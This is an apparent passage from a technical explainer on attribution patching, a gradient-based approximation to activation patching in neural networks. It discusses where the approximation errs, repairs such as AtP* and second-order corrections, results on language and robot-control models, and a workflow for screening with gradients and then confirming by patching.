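If a′ is zero, the estimate is the negative of the activation times its gradient. Without the minus sign, this is the product that HiResCAM sums over channels. When the activation is a word's embedding, this product is the gradient-times-embedding score for text.

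Attribution patching is easier to check than a heatmap. Each estimate predicts how one output changes when one activation is replaced with a specific value, so running the model once with that replacement gives the number the estimate should equal. Any difference is an error in the estimate, because both numbers use the same replacement value.

### A worked example

A logistic unit turns an input x into 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. At x = 6 its output is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.0025. Suppose the second prompt moves x to 0. The gradient estimate of the change in output is −6 × 0.0025 = −0.015, but the output falls to 0.5, a change of −0.50, which is more than 30 times as large as the estimate.

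Starting from the other prompt gives the opposite error. At x = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that moving x to 6 will raise the output by 1.5, three times the actual rise of 0.50. The same two activations can therefore give a missed effect or an exaggerated one, depending on the starting prompt. Integrated gradients would give the exact change, but it needs many passes for each part.

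### Poor estimates can still find the right connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the method to find circuits, which are small sets of edges (connections between a model's parts) that carry out a task. They ranked edges by the size of their estimated effects and compared the top-ranked ones with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. On two tasks, the ranking separated circuit edges from the rest better than ACDC, a slower method that actually patches the edges. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

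For one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the model was small enough to measure the edges' effects directly. The estimates agreed poorly with the measurements (R² = 0.27).

Both results can hold because finding a circuit requires only that the important edges rank near the top. Suppose four edges have measured effects of 10, 6, 1 and 1 and estimated effects of 4, 16, 2 and 2. R² is only 0.13, but the two edges with the largest measured effects also have the highest estimates. The known circuits also differ from the measured effects. People found the circuits by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect.

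The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. This slope equals the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the two spreads, so the estimates and the measured effects must have had about the same spread. The slope therefore doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. They did find overestimates for some edges, however. When they gradually moved an activation on such an edge towards its replacement value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the total change.

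The choice of output can also make every estimate useless. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patching and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using outputs such as the difference between the scores of two answers.

### Missed effects and their repair

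Kramár and colleagues looked for large effects that attribution patching misses and found many among the queries and keys of attention heads. When only one key changes, the attention its token receives is a logistic function of how well the key matches the query. If a head already gives a token nearly all its attention, the gradient is therefore close to zero, as it is for the unit at x = 6, and can miss the effect of a large change to the key.

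Their repair calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

repaired estimate = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

In the example, the repair would calculate the change of −0.50 exactly, and any remaining error would arise after the attention step. Applying the repair to all queries and keys together takes less computing than two forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of missed effects.

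Effects can also cancel out. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so that its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. The method with both repairs is called AtP\*.

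The evidence that cancellation causes these errors is mixed. Of the three neurons that the second repair helped most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps two indirect routes that cancel. Averaging over many prompts also reduces the repair's benefit, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair.

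Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found the parts with the largest effects in far fewer runs when they patched in order of estimated effect than when they used alternatives such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text.

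### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. For large replacements, they divide the move into equal steps and add up the corrected estimates for each step.

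The logistic unit shows why the steps can be necessary. At x = 6 the curve is almost straight as well as flat, so the extra term only changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, whereas five steps give −0.49.

The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the name task, the model has to output the name of the person who received something in a story about two people.

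| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

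On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot the correct value so much that the error more than doubled. On factual questions, even five steps left most of the error. Corrected steps and integrated gradients should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Gemma-2-2B, five corrected steps and integrated gradients both have an error of about 41%. Either the output changes very abruptly along the way, or the estimates and the measurements don't refer to exactly the same replacement.

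The estimates again ranked heads fairly well despite large errors in size. On Gemma-2-2B's factual questions, they put about 86% of pairs of heads in the measured order. On Pythia-410M, the figure was about 68%.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the patched part. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors of over 750%. They conclude that local repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete. But AtP\* addresses queries and keys, which feed directly into the attention calculation, and computing that step exactly evidently helps.

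The correction's compute requirements limit its use. Each head needs two backward passes for one step and ten for five steps, whereas attribution patching needs only one backward pass for all heads. For the largest models, one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with an estimated 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error, so it is the better choice for measuring the effect of a particular head on a particular prompt.

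Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. For the logistic unit, the score is about 3, far above their threshold of 0.3, so it correctly gives a warning even though the one-step correction fails. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all parts, and about a third of those flags were correct. In GPT-2, it flagged a head that ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised that head to 12th. Computing the score takes as much computation as one corrected step because both use the same second-order term. The score is most useful for deciding which parts to patch directly.

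### Two robot-control models with opposite results

Good agreement on one model does not guarantee good agreement on another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right". They patched activations from the original instruction into the run with the altered one, layer by layer, and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

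The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). The worst errors in π0.5 came from swapped directions. At four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were clearly negative. Leaving these cases out hardly changed the correlation (0.097), so they weren't the only problem.

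Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation, as in the logistic example. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 differ in too many ways to tell which feature of π0.5 is responsible. They measured effects only in a subset of layers, which may have influenced the correlations, but this selection alone would hardly explain such a large gap. Tests on GR00T N1.7 alone would have given no reason to distrust the method.

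### Small errors close to the output

The estimates can be very accurate when little computation remains between the patched state and the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the last internal state before the output in fourteen language models. In thirteen of them, the first-order estimate typically differed from the true average effect by 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. It was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which passes its output scores through an S-shaped function that limits their size.

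These figures use the gradient halfway between the two activations, whereas attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting activation. The theory predicts that using the starting gradient doubles the error and reverses its sign, averaged over both directions of a patch. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the ratio of the errors was close to the prediction. Adding a third of the starting-point estimate to two thirds of the halfway estimate can therefore cancel most of the error. For the logistic unit, the starting-point estimate averaged over both directions is −0.76 and the halfway estimate is −0.27, so the combination gives −0.43, much closer to −0.50 than either. The rule applies to the last state because everything the model uses for its answer passes through it. Earlier in the network, other positions in the text also feed into the answer, and many more nonlinear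 steps follow.

Patching only part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the output is their sum, and switching to a second prompt raises the first number by 1 but leaves the second unchanged. Patching in the whole activation from the second prompt raises the output by 1. Patching only its component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises the output by 1.21, because this also increases the second number. Methods that learn which part to patch often choose such directions when training rewards them for a large effect. A part with a larger effect than the whole may therefore reflect the method used to choose it rather than what the network does on its own.

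### Screening, confirming and sampling

A sensible way to combine the two methods is as follows:

1. **Fix the comparison.** Choose the two prompts and an output whose gradient isn't zero at the start, such as the difference between the scores of two answers.
2. **Screen with gradients.** Estimate the effect of every part, using the repaired version for queries and keys.
3. **Confirm the leaders.** Patch the parts with the largest estimates, whatever their sign, and continue down the list until the measured effects are too small to matter. This exposes the exaggerated estimates.
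4. **Sample the rest.** Divide the remaining parts into groups by rank and patch a few from each. Large measured effects here mean that the screening missed something.
5. **Patch the rest in batches.** A small sample can easily overlook a few large effects. If 10 of 10,000 low-ranked parts matter, a random sample of 64 has only a 6% chance of including one. Patching the 10,000 parts in 100 batches of 100 covers them all in 100 runs, although effects within a batch can cancel.

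Kramár and colleagues use random subsets for the last step. They compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given part with the average effect of those that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the size of any effect they could have missed. This assumes that the effects of the parts are roughly additive.

Measuring a small sample exactly can also improve the estimates that are not measured. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample spread evenly over the ranking, take the median error, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the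 same time checking more of the largest estimates. A sample of 32 or 64 gave most of the gain.

The sample has to be representative. When the researchers calculated the shift from the top-ranked items instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the shift is mainly useful for estimating the sizes of smaller effects. The shift also outperformed the second-order corrections in the settings they tested.

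Reusing errors from earlier prompts is riskier. It reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but increased it by 52% on the name task in one model.

### The effect depends on the contrast

Even when patching is exact, the effect it measures depends on the two prompts being compared. The correct answer to both the Barcelona and Beijing prompts is a country. A neuron that makes the model answer with a country, rather than a mayor or a language, may have the same activation on both, so patching it changes nothing. Its effect would appear if the second prompt were about the language spoken in Barcelona. Kramár and colleagues mention the same problem for attention heads, whose queries show no effect if they don't differ between the prompts.

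The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose the output is the larger of two values, as in the earlier case, but the values are now activations that are both 1 on the first prompt and both 0 on the second. Replacing one activation in the first run with its value from the second has no effect, but the reverse patch raises the output from 0 to 1. Both results are needed to show that the activations can substitute for each other.

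In the robot study, changing the instruction to use synonyms or name absent objects had little measured effect on either model, while swapping directions or leaving the instruction empty had a much larger effect. A claim that a layer "uses the instruction" therefore needs to specify which change was tested, and testing several kinds of change shows how far the claim holds.
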